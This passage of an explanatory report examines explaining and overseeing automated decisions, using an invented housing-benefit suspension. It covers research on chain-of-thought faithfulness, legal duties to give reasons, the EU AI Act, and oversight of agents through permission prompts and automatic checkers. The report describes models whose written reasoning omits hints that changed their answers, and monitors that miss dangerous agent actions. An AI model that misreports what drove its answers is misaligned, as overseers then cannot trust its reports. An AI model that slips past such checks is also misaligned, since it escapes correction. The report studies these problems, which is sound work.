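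| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data list this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor's opinion had the second-lowest acknowledgement rate with one scorer and the highest with the other. A likely reason is that the word search counts any mention as an acknowledgement. A model might write that a professor favours C, appear to work the problem out independently, and arrive at C. Whether that counts as an honest account depends on the scorer's definition, and Young didn't have people label a sample to settle it.

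The wording of the hints matters too. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of them in Young's experiment, nearly twice the figure in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the gap comes from his more explicit hints, a looser standard and possible updates to the model. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 25% or 75% as a fixed property of a model. It seems safer to conclude that every model in the two studies sometimes left out a hint that had changed its answer. Among Young's models, the acknowledgement rate, as judged by Claude, ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size predicted it poorly.

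Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, using a cruder word search. Hints appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. With one OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this systematic suppression, which may be too strong, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and a short reply has little room for reasons. The gap still matters for record-keeping, because if the benefits office files only the final recommendation, it may discard the only mention of the earlier reviewer's note.

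Hint experiments detect only the factors that researchers thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it with a different argument each time. The office could ask whether the tenancy rent is higher than the landlord's figure, then ask whether it is lower. If the model answers yes to both and explains each answer, at least one explanation is unreliable. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

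Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself, by cutting a chain of thought short or inserting an error, and then see what answer the model gives. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes earlier work in which models still reached the right answer after such changes. If the office removed the sentence comparing the dates and got the same recommendation, the recommendation may not have depended on that sentence, though the model could also have made the comparison again without writing it down. The same paper reports an objection from Parcalabescu and Frank that all these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not what happens inside it.

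### Reasoning that a person can follow

Researchers at Google DeepMind set aside faithfulness because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to measure it directly. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measure two other properties of the text, each on a scale from 0 to 4:

- *Legibility* is whether the person who asked the question can follow the reasoning. This is narrower than being able to test the decision.
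- *Coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning that the person would need to reach the same answer.

A language model assigns the scores. In one example, the task is to find the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A complete solution in German to a question in English gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. The single line "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but only 2 for coverage, because it skips the steps before it.

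On hard questions in science, mathematics and visual puzzles, five models had scores, converted to percentages, of 97.3% to 99.9% for legibility and 95.3% to 99.4% for coverage. The few lapses in coverage included answers that the reasoning never mentioned and a case where a model seemed to guess a crucial step and hide the guess.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 98.1% for coverage here, although it acknowledged only 39% of the influential hints in Anthropic's experiment. Both results can hold because a text can contain a complete route to an answer that the model reached in some other way. In another of the triangle examples, the model works out the correct answer, rejects it in favour of an imaginary "Newton's law of triangles", gets 2.92, and then answers 5 anyway. Its reasoning still gets full marks for both properties. Likewise, an explanation that argues clearly from the two rents and rule 12 to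 a suspension would score 4 on both, even if the tenant's address had decided the matter.

Emmons and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They scored only correct answers to hard questions, because a model that can't solve a problem without writing out the steps has to put its real reasoning in the text. On easy questions, the text may be a rationalisation. This limits how far their results apply to the benefits office, since comparing two dates is easy for a current model. They also warn that their scores might overestimate how well people can monitor models outside benchmarks, and advise developers not to train models to improve the scores, because that would make the scores less informative.

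Reasoning can be useful to an overseer even when it is incomplete. Researchers call it *monitorable* if someone reading it can detect misbehaviour, which is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Dou, Wei and colleagues) found that monitors that could read a model's reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only its actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes the suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments behind this work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

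Some of the newest research looks inside the model instead. A *probe* is a simple program that learns to predict something from the numbers a model computes internally. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes predicted whether a model would use a planted hint. The probes did as well before the model started writing its reasoning as a language model that read the whole text, and they did better once the reasoning was finished. The internal numbers therefore contained information about the hint that the language model reading the text missed, but predicting that a model will use a hint doesn't explain how the model uses it.

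Wang, He and colleagues (October 2026) took this further in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They translate the internal computation behind each piece of the reasoning into words, then train a classifier on that text to detect unfaithful reasoning. They report that the method works across different datasets and models. Methods like these need access to the model's internals, so a benefits office that rents a language model would probably have to ask the supplier to run them.

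### A model simple enough to read

Rudin wants high-stakes decisions to rely on models that people can read directly, which would avoid most of these problems because the models wouldn't need a separate explanation. She argues that an explanation of a "black box", a model too complicated or secret for people to understand, can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would compute the same thing as the model, and the office could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for the other 10%, and its readers may not know which cases those are.

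Her main example compares COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant, with a list of three rules that a learning algorithm produced. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on data from one Florida county.

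Anyone can work out what the list will predict in the next case. They can also object to it, perhaps because it predicts that a 19-year-old man with a clean record will be arrested. The list is also harder to apply wrongly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error, compared with about 3% for a form with three entries.

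For the benefits office, a readable model might give two points for different rents in the same month and one for a landlord who hasn't answered, and flag a case at two points. If the developers had included a point for an eastern address, an auditor would see it immediately. A tenant who explained the difference in rents could recalculate her own score. The model still wouldn't show whether two points was the right number, or whether the caseworker thought about the flag before he confirmed it.

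Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are less accurate, which is the usual objection to them, at least for data organised into meaningful categories, such as age or rent. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions by more than the choice of algorithm had. She also suggests why accurate simple models might be common. Many different models often fit a limited amount of data almost equally well, and the larger and more varied the set of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. She presents this as a theory, and most of her evidence comes from areas where she has worked.

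A later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), more carefully claims that accuracy almost always falls if a model has to be extremely small, but that there is no evidence that it generally falls if a model has to be understandable. An understandable model doesn't have to be tiny. Rudin describes lending models with hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan, so the lender can explain a refusal by showing the applicant the rule that applied.

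If a readable model turned out to be less accurate, the philosophers Buijsman is responding to would count that against it. But Rudin's proposed rule mostly avoids this argument, because it would ban a black box only where a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Under either rule, the benefits office would have to find out how much accuracy, if any, it gains from the complicated model, which it may never have done.

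Other objections are practical. A readable model takes more expert time to build, and a company can't easily charge for three rules that anybody can copy. Judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it. Rudin thinks the extra work is small compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a high-stakes decision, but she sees no solution to the commercial problem except policy.

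Rudin's case is weakest where no readable model exists. For pictures, she points to networks that compare parts of an image with parts of training examples, such as a bird's head with the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow. The networks actually use these comparisons to reach their answers, and they have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. But each network learns its own measure of similarity, so a reader can see which parts matched but not necessarily why. Rudin also wrote before today's language models existed, and nobody has a short list of rules for interpreting a tenant's letter that works as well as they do.

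The office could still limit a language model to finding the rents and dates in the documents and quoting the passages. A short program could then apply rule 12. A supervisor could check the quotations and read the rule, and nobody would need to know how the model found the passages. This works for rule 12 because it has definite conditions, but it wouldn't work for a question such as whether a tenant's explanation is believable.

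### Claims that anyone can check

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it contains a claim that a reader can check. Suppose a language model reviews the woman's suspension and writes that the landlord's return ends on 31 March but the tenancy begins on 1 June. The supervisor can open the two documents and confirm both dates. He should then lift the suspension, even if the model reached its conclusion some other way and found the dates afterwards. Similarly, mathematicians accept a valid proof however its author came up with it.

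The explanation then serves as a justification, so its claim must be true and must be enough to settle the question under the rule. "This claimant resembles past fraudsters" fails because the supervisor has nothing to look up and rule 12 doesn't mention resemblance. Whether an office may defend a decision with a reason it found later is a separate question that depends on the law.

Checking claims one by one also can't reveal how the system chooses its cases. For example, the model that uses only the tenant's address would flag only eastern claims even if 200 tenants in each district had documents that conflict for the same month. Caseworkers would check the flagged claims properly, dismiss the ones where the documents agree, and suspend 200 payments. Each suspension would be correct under rule 12 and have a true reason on file, but the 200 western tenants in the same position would keep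 their money. An auditor could discover this by taking a sample of western claims, changing only the address, and running the model again.

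## What records and reasons does the law require?

Suppose the woman appeals, and the office realises that its two rent figures come from different months. By then it has also discovered an undeclared lodger. An American court wouldn't let the office justify the suspension by citing the lodger instead, because judges there assess a government agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted.

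### Changing the reason afterwards

The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Commission, which regulates financial markets, had to approve the reorganisation of a company that owned water, gas and electricity businesses. While the Commission considered one plan after another, the company's managers bought 12,407 preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the final plan, those shares would have become stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The Commission accepted that the managers had bought openly and at a fair price. It still refused to let them convert their shares as other shareholders could, because it believed courts had already forbidden people in positions of trust to trade in this way.

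The courts had not done this. The Commission then offered the Supreme Court a better argument, based on its own experience. It said that managers control the timing of a reorganisation, which gives them an advantage even if each purchase looks fair. The Court agreed that the Commission could act on such considerations, but said the Commission had not done so in this case. The Court judged the order "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done", and sent the case back.

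An appeal court will uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, because sending the case back would waste time. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, adds that the Supreme Court regularly upholds legislation on grounds Congress never stated. The Court treats agencies differently because Congress gave certain judgements to them alone. A court that upheld the order on a ground the Commission had never adopted would be making the Commission's decision for it.

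Justice Black, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the Commission's grounds were clear enough and that the Court was merely asking it to "use more words". He had a point, since the Commission reconsidered, rewrote its reasoning and reached the same result, which the Court upheld in 1947.

The same complaint came up in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), also known as the *DACA Decision*. The DACA programme allowed about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children without authorisation to apply for protection from deportation and permission to work. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting head of the department, decided to end it on the sole ground that it was illegal. A court found her explanation inadequate and gave the department time to improve it. Her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left Duke's decision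 in place and argued that DACA was illegal, that it was at least legally doubtful, and that there were policy grounds for ending it, such as sending a message of firm enforcement.

The Court refused to consider the last two reasons because they were not in Duke's memo and Nielsen had added them without making a new decision. An agency whose explanation fails can either explain its original reasoning more fully or make a new decision, for any reasons it likes, provided it follows the procedure for new decisions.

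Justice Kavanaugh called this a useless formality, and argued that the ban on late reasons should apply to an agency's lawyers but not to its head. The majority replied that a late reason is a problem whoever gives it. Giving reasons early lets the people affected respond while it still matters, and makes it less likely that an agency has picked a reason because it sounds good in court. It also spares judges and litigants from responding to reasons that keep changing.

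A court can't see what an official was thinking when they made a decision, so it uses the date a reason was given as a rough test of sincerity. The test will exclude some sincere reasons, but that seems acceptable because an agency with a good new reason can usually act on it openly.

Under the American rule, the office couldn't defend its September suspension by pointing to the lodger. It could issue a new suspension under whatever rule covers lodgers, and the woman could answer that accusation separately. She could still claim the rent for the weeks before the new decision.

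### Good decisions with bad reasons

European Union law imposes a general duty to give reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Union's legal acts to "state the reasons on which they are based", and Article 41 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights includes reasons in a person's right to good administration. Both articles are aimed at EU institutions, so a town's benefits office would mainly be subject to its own country's rules.

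EU judges treat missing or inadequate reasons as a fault separate from any mistake in the decision. In *Commission v Ireland & Ors* (2009), the European Commission had ordered three countries to recover tax exemptions on fuel oil. One provision might have protected the exemptions, but the Commission wrote only that it "did not apply in this case". A lower court annulled the order for lack of reasons, although none of the challengers' 23 arguments had raised this point. The Court of Justice of the European Communities set that judgment aside, but agreed that judges may and even must raise missing reasons themselves. It also agreed that the lower court had not decided whether the provision applied by annulling the order on this ground.

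The two faults can therefore occur separately. If both of the woman's documents had covered June and her letter had said only "in line with regulations", the suspension would have been right but badly reasoned. Her actual suspension, with the usable record, is well documented but wrong. Similarly, Duke lost the DACA case because she hadn't considered keeping the protection from deportation while dropping the other benefits, or how much people had come to rely on DACA, although nobody disputed that she had the legal authority to end the programme.

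How much an EU institution can repair its reasons later depends on how inadequate they were at first. Union Syndicale's *Failure to state reasons* (2026) describes a recent case in which the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, left an employee off a list of staff moving to a higher grade. Neither that decision nor the Board's rejection of his complaint gave a reason specific to him. A staff committee had voted three to two against recommending him. A lower court held that he could have inferred from the committee's opinion that his merits fell short, and it let the Board complete its reasons during the lawsuit.

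In January 2026 the Court of Justice overruled the lower court and annulled the decision. An institution that gave no reasons can't supply them in court. Reasons count as none if they are contradictory, unintelligible, or so incomplete that the person can't follow the institution's thinking at all. If the reasons were merely inadequate, the institution may add to them only in exceptional cases, such as a recruitment competition with too many candidates for it to give each one proper reasons in time. Judges must then check that the person had a real chance to respond.

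An EU institution can still give or amend its reasons when it answers the person's internal complaint, before the case reaches court. The lawyer who wrote the newsletter represents EU staff and welcomes the judgment. He argues that the lower court's approach would have encouraged administrations to withhold their reasons until the case went to court. That seems right, and that practice would harm a tenant with no lawyer more than an EU official.

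The test for adequate reasons is whether they show the institution's reasoning clearly enough for the person to understand the decision and a court to review it. This leaves a lot to judgement, and Australian law is more concrete. Brandes cites a general rule there that where a statute requires written reasons, they must set out the findings on important questions of fact and refer to the evidence for each. Under rule 12, one such question is whether both documents cover the same period. A caseworker who had to write a finding on that next to the evidence might well have noticed the dates.

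### The AI Act

These duties apply to a decision no matter how the decider reached it. The EU's AI Act also regulates the software used in making it. Most of the Act's requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Those listed in Annex III include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The fraud model would probably count as high-risk, although the list doesn't mention suspending a payment. The Act calls the company that develops the system the *provider* and the office that uses it the *deployer*.

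Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must capture events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after it goes on sale and while it is in use. Logs for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, must also record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. The article sets no such minimum for a benefits system, so its log could satisfy Article 12 without recording what the caseworker checked.

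Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and explain how to interpret its output and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs. The instructions must also include, where appropriate, the system's performance on particular groups of people. An honest provider of the fraud model would warn that most of the known frauds in the training data came from the east, if it knew this.

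Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 adds that the deployer must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An office could meet both requirements with nothing on file except "approved by J. Smith, 14:02", because neither article requires a record of whether Smith considered overriding the output.

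Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for a benefits dispute. An auditor who arrived a year after the woman's suspension might find that the office had deleted the log. The auditor and the office would then have to argue about whether six months suited the system's purpose.

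The right that matters most to her is in Article 86, which lets a person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". It covers decisions based on the output of most systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where no other EU law provides the same right.

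"Main elements" could mean almost anything from a sentence to a whole file. The office might reply that the score helped to select her claim and that a caseworker then found two different rents, which would be true but would omit the dates. A court could reasonably hold that the dates are a main element when the rule depends on them, but the text doesn't settle this.

Most of this isn't in force yet. Under the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Omnibus, the duties in Articles 12 and 14 apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, according to Zhao and colleagues. The fraud model would fall under the earlier date. The European Commission's original proposal postponed whole sections of the Act, which also contain Articles 13, 19 and 26. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it is less clear when it applies. Even if it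 already does, it depends on a definition of "high-risk" in one of the sections the proposal postponed.

Technical standards should eventually fill in some of the detail about logs. The main ones are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2026 that standards bodies were still drafting guidance on logging. They also found that the guidance they could read specifies what a system should record, but not which records would settle a particular claim. An office that waits for the standards may therefore get a well-formatted log and still have to work out what the log needs to prove.

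### A ten-euro phone contract

EU data protection law gives some people a right to an explanation of a score. The leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found that she couldn't afford it. She asked how the firm had reached that result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The dispute over what this means reached the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025.

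The Court held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to produce her result, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation. The Court's word "actually" matters more, because it means a plausible account of how credit scores usually work wouldn't be enough. The judgment therefore requires something close to faithfulness.

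Firms often answer requests like this by saying the method is a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied access where disclosure would endanger a business secret, but the Court rejected any such blanket rule. If a firm believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

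This arrangement is sensible because the firm no longer judges its own claim to secrecy. The authority can examine the whole method, while the woman receives only the part that concerns her. But someone at the authority or court must have the time and skill to understand the method, and a person disputing a ten-euro contract must be unusually persistent to get that far.

The benefits office might not have this duty, because the GDPR right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing, and a caseworker confirmed the woman's suspension. However, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Whether the right applies could therefore depend on how often caseworkers confirm the system's flags. The woman has a good argument that the score was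 the real decision if they confirm 99 of every 100, but a much weaker one if they dismiss half.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, normally gives a lender 30 days to tell an applicant about a refusal. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. It can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

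The official commentary on the regulation also requires lenders to give their real reasons. If a lender used a scoring system, its reasons must come from the factors that the system actually scored, even when the applicant won't see how those factors relate to credit. The commentary gives the example of "age of automobile", which a lender couldn't replace with a more respectable-sounding reason such as income.

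But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short. The commentary also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. An applicant may therefore receive four accurate reasons and still not know what to correct.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American regulator for consumer finance, explained in circulars in 2022 and 2023 how this applies to AI. It said a lender can't excuse vague reasons by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm, or choose the closest reason on a sample form if none is accurate. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, and it can withdraw a circular without any change in the law. Withdrawal should give lenders little comfort, because the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes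 from the regulation and its commentary, not from the circulars.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is broader than credit law or data protection law. It binds federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so it would still cover the fraud model if a caseworker clicked to confirm each result. Before using a system, the department must complete and publish an impact assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. Duties such as outside review increase with the level, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. People are also entitled to an explanation of how and why the department reached a decision about them, and of how to challenge it.

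The directive comes closest to covering the whole process, from commissioning to complaint. But the department fills in its own assessment, and the directive is probably harder for a claimant to enforce because it is a government policy, not a statute.

### The housing suspension under each rule

The table treats each rule as if it applied to the woman's case, although no single office would face all of them.

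| Rule | What it would add | What it would leave unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| American rule on stated grounds | The office must defend the suspension on the two rents and can't switch to the lodger | Why the model picked her file |
| EU duty to state reasons | Clear reasons specific to her, normally with the decision | Whether the model and its data were sound |
| AI Act, Articles 12 to 14, 19 and 26 | A log kept for at least six months, instructions, trained overseers | What the caseworker and Smith checked |
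| AI Act, Article 86 | On request, the role of the score and the main elements of the decision | Whether the dates count as a main element |
| GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | How her data led to a score of 0.82 | Whether rule 12 allowed the suspension |
| American credit notices | The factors that did most to raise her score | Why those factors count, and what the caseworker did |
| Canada's directive | A published assessment, an explanation and a route of challenge | Whether anyone compared the dates |

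The rules tend to cover either the caseworker's reasons or the model, but not both. If the office says it suspended her because of the two rents, an American court will examine the rents and may never learn about the score. The GDPR and the credit rules focus on the model, but even a complete account of how it reached 0.82 wouldn't mention the landlord's return ending in March.

None of these rules clearly requires the office to state what the suspension doesn't establish, which was Brandes's seventh question. Another agency could still read her file as a finding of fraud.

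### Does AI need a new kind of record?

Some lawyers think that gaps like these call for a new type of record. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes one for American federal agencies, which had reported 3,611 uses of AI by April 2026 and classed 445 of them as "high-impact". He wants a "scrutable state", whose actions courts, Congress and the public can understand and attribute to someone. (He describes scrutability as roughly the inverse of James C. Scott's legibility, because citizens are the ones doing the reading.)

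Caputo thinks agencies need expertise to handle complicated problems, but that this expertise makes their decisions hard for anyone else to judge. The usual legal response has been to require more procedure, which has itself become hard to follow. His example is a recent change to the American limit on fine-particle air pollution. Changing that one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page introduction to what the law calls a "concise general statement".

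He proposes three changes:

- A *Model and System Dossier* would become part of the official record whenever an agency used AI in a decision. It would document the system's purpose, how the agency evaluated and monitored it, and which version was running.
- A *material-model-change trigger* would define when updating a system amounts to changing the rule it applies. The agency would then have to follow the procedure for changing a rule.
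- Under *deference to audit*, courts would no longer defer to an agency's general expertise. They would check whether the agency had audited its AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

The opposing view is that existing law already establishes what an explanation should cover. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017) surveyed American law with a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. They found that the law varies widely in when it requires an explanation, but that the required content is fairly consistent and concerns whether and how certain factors affected the outcome. People might need to know what the main factors were, whether changing one would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases ended differently. The group thought AI systems could generally provide such explanations, though this could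 sometimes be a considerable burden, and recommended holding the systems for now to a similar standard as people.

They also point out that explanations take time that people could spend on other work, so society demands them selectively. They say it does so only when the decision affects somebody else, knowing about a mistake would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one. The last condition is hard for the tenant to meet, because she has only a stock letter and would need the explanation to find evidence of a mistake. The EU approach suits her better because it normally requires reasons before anyone has alleged an error.

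Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, make a deeper objection to using the same standard for people and machines. A duty to give reasons improves human decisions partly because people care what others will think of them. A caseworker who has to sign a reason may check the file again to avoid embarrassment. Software that generates a reason feels no such pressure. Its explanation can still make the system look more authoritative, so the public may trust the decisions more even though they are no better. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that regulators should rethink the right to explanation. Their argument is weaker where a person really decides and has to sign the reasons, as can happen in rule 12 cases. It also applies much less to Caputo's dossier, which would consist mainly of tests and version histories.

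The older duties are enough to correct the mistake in the woman's own case. A lawyer who obtained proper reasons for the suspension would see the dates and win the appeal, even without a dossier on the fraud model.

The older duties work less well when the model changes. Suppose the supplier replaces version 3.2 with version 3.3, and among 10,000 claims, 300 rise above the threshold of 0.75 and 290 fall below it. The number of flagged claims grows by only 10, so nobody at the office is likely to notice, although the software now treats 590 households differently. No official has amended rule 12 or made a decision that anyone could appeal. Each new suspension may rest on a true and sufficient reason, and so comply with the law on reasons. Caputo's trigger would at least require somebody to ask whether the update had changed the office's policy. Deciding which updates are "material" would be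 difficult, and the example shows that the change in the total number of flags would be a poor test.

Deference to audit is the riskiest of the three proposals. An audit can show that a system performs well on average, but the woman needs to know whether the office had grounds to stop *her* payment. A court satisfied with a good audit might look less closely at those grounds, which would weaken the protection *Chenery* gives. An audit's value would also depend on who set the standards, since Robodebt would have passed an audit of its arithmetic.

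Caputo expects his approach to reduce paperwork, because an agency could reuse one evaluation across many decisions. He accepts that agencies would need to test it in each field. Much of the dossier's content already appears in the records that Cobbe and colleagues recommend, so the main novelty is its legal status. An agency that keeps such records voluntarily can stop when money is short, but if the dossier were part of the official record, a court could ask why it was missing.

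## How can people oversee more decisions than they can read?

Suppose the benefits office has an AI agent check the rents on 400 claims overnight, taking about ten steps for each. By morning the log has 4,000 entries, and a supervisor would need nearly 17 hours to read them at 15 seconds each. The agent also writes a summary: "Checked 400 claims and recommended 31 suspensions." The supervisor can read that in seconds, but it leaves out that in six of the 31 cases the agent compared rents from different periods.

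Real agents already work at this scale. The AI company Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Each request set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

### Clicking "approve"

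An agent can ask permission before every step, but people who see a long series of these prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because a careful reader would also approve 97 of every 100 commands if 97 were harmless. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. But someone can also reject a plan simply because they want something different.

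Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do programming work. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while a language model acting as an automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects.

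The testers refused only six commands that the checker would have allowed, so requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the checker the default, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands that control the computer directly. An auditor looking for a decision about a particular action may therefore find only a general permission granted months earlier.

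Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does between one request and the next. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

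The interruption rate is a weak measure of oversight. Anthropic points out that someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt. People also interrupt for different reasons. In 32% of interruptions they were supplying missing technical information or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. These figures don't show how many dangerous actions people caught.

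On Anthropic's service for software developers, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where a mistake is probably harder to spot.

### Asking about fewer things

An agent could ask its supervisor only about steps that nobody can undo. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions on its service for developers and classed 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. At that rate, the supervisor would get about 32 questions from the overnight run.

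Somebody first has to decide which steps count as irreversible. A suspension looks reversible because the office can repay the money, but repayment won't help a tenant whose landlord has already evicted her. Anthropic's 0.8% is also only an estimate, because a language model classified each action without seeing the rest of the session.

Software that picks out dangerous actions can miss some of them or flag safe ones, and reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. An earlier version of Anthropic's checker used a fast filter to flag anything suspicious and a slower second stage to recheck whatever the filter had flagged. The table applies the published error rates to an invented set of 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous.

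| | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed | Total flags | Dangerous actions among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 867 | 19 (2%) |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 57 | 17 (30%) |

A person who had to read 867 flags to find 19 dangerous actions would probably tire as the testers did. The second stage removes most of that work but lets two more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between 9% and 30%. Anthropic avoids most of the reading by sending a blocked action back to the agent, which looks for a safer route. The software calls in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

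The supervisor could also approve the agent's plan instead of its steps. Suppose the plan for the overnight run is to find two rents for each claim, compare them, and recommend a suspension if they differ. He would have one page to read and might notice that the plan doesn't mention dates. Correcting it would prevent the mistake in all 400 claims, which is a better use of his time than catching it in one.

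When someone approves a plan, it can still be unclear what they agreed to. Anthropic looked at dangerous actions that its checker had missed. In most cases, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A person reading the log afterwards could make the same mistake.

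A plan should therefore include limits that software can enforce. For the firm whose agent sends emails, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the mail gateway check for a matching approval before delivering any email. The gateway would then block an email to an unapproved recipient, even if the agent had classified it as allowed under the plan.

### Tying the account to the log

When the supervisor does read about a decision, he needs more than the agent's description of it. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *Minimal Explanation Packet*, which combines an explanation with the evidence behind it and some signs of whether it is reliable. The paper's example is an agent that books flights. The right-hand column applies the idea to one of the overnight claims.

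| Part of the packet | Flight-booking agent | Recommended suspension (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | An account linking the agent's reasoning to its actions | "The rents differ by £140 (entries 212 and 215)." |
| Evidence and context | The customer's request, what went into and came out of each tool, changes of plan | Entry 212: tenancy agreement, £780 from 1 June. Entry 215: landlord's return, £640 for the year to 31 March. |
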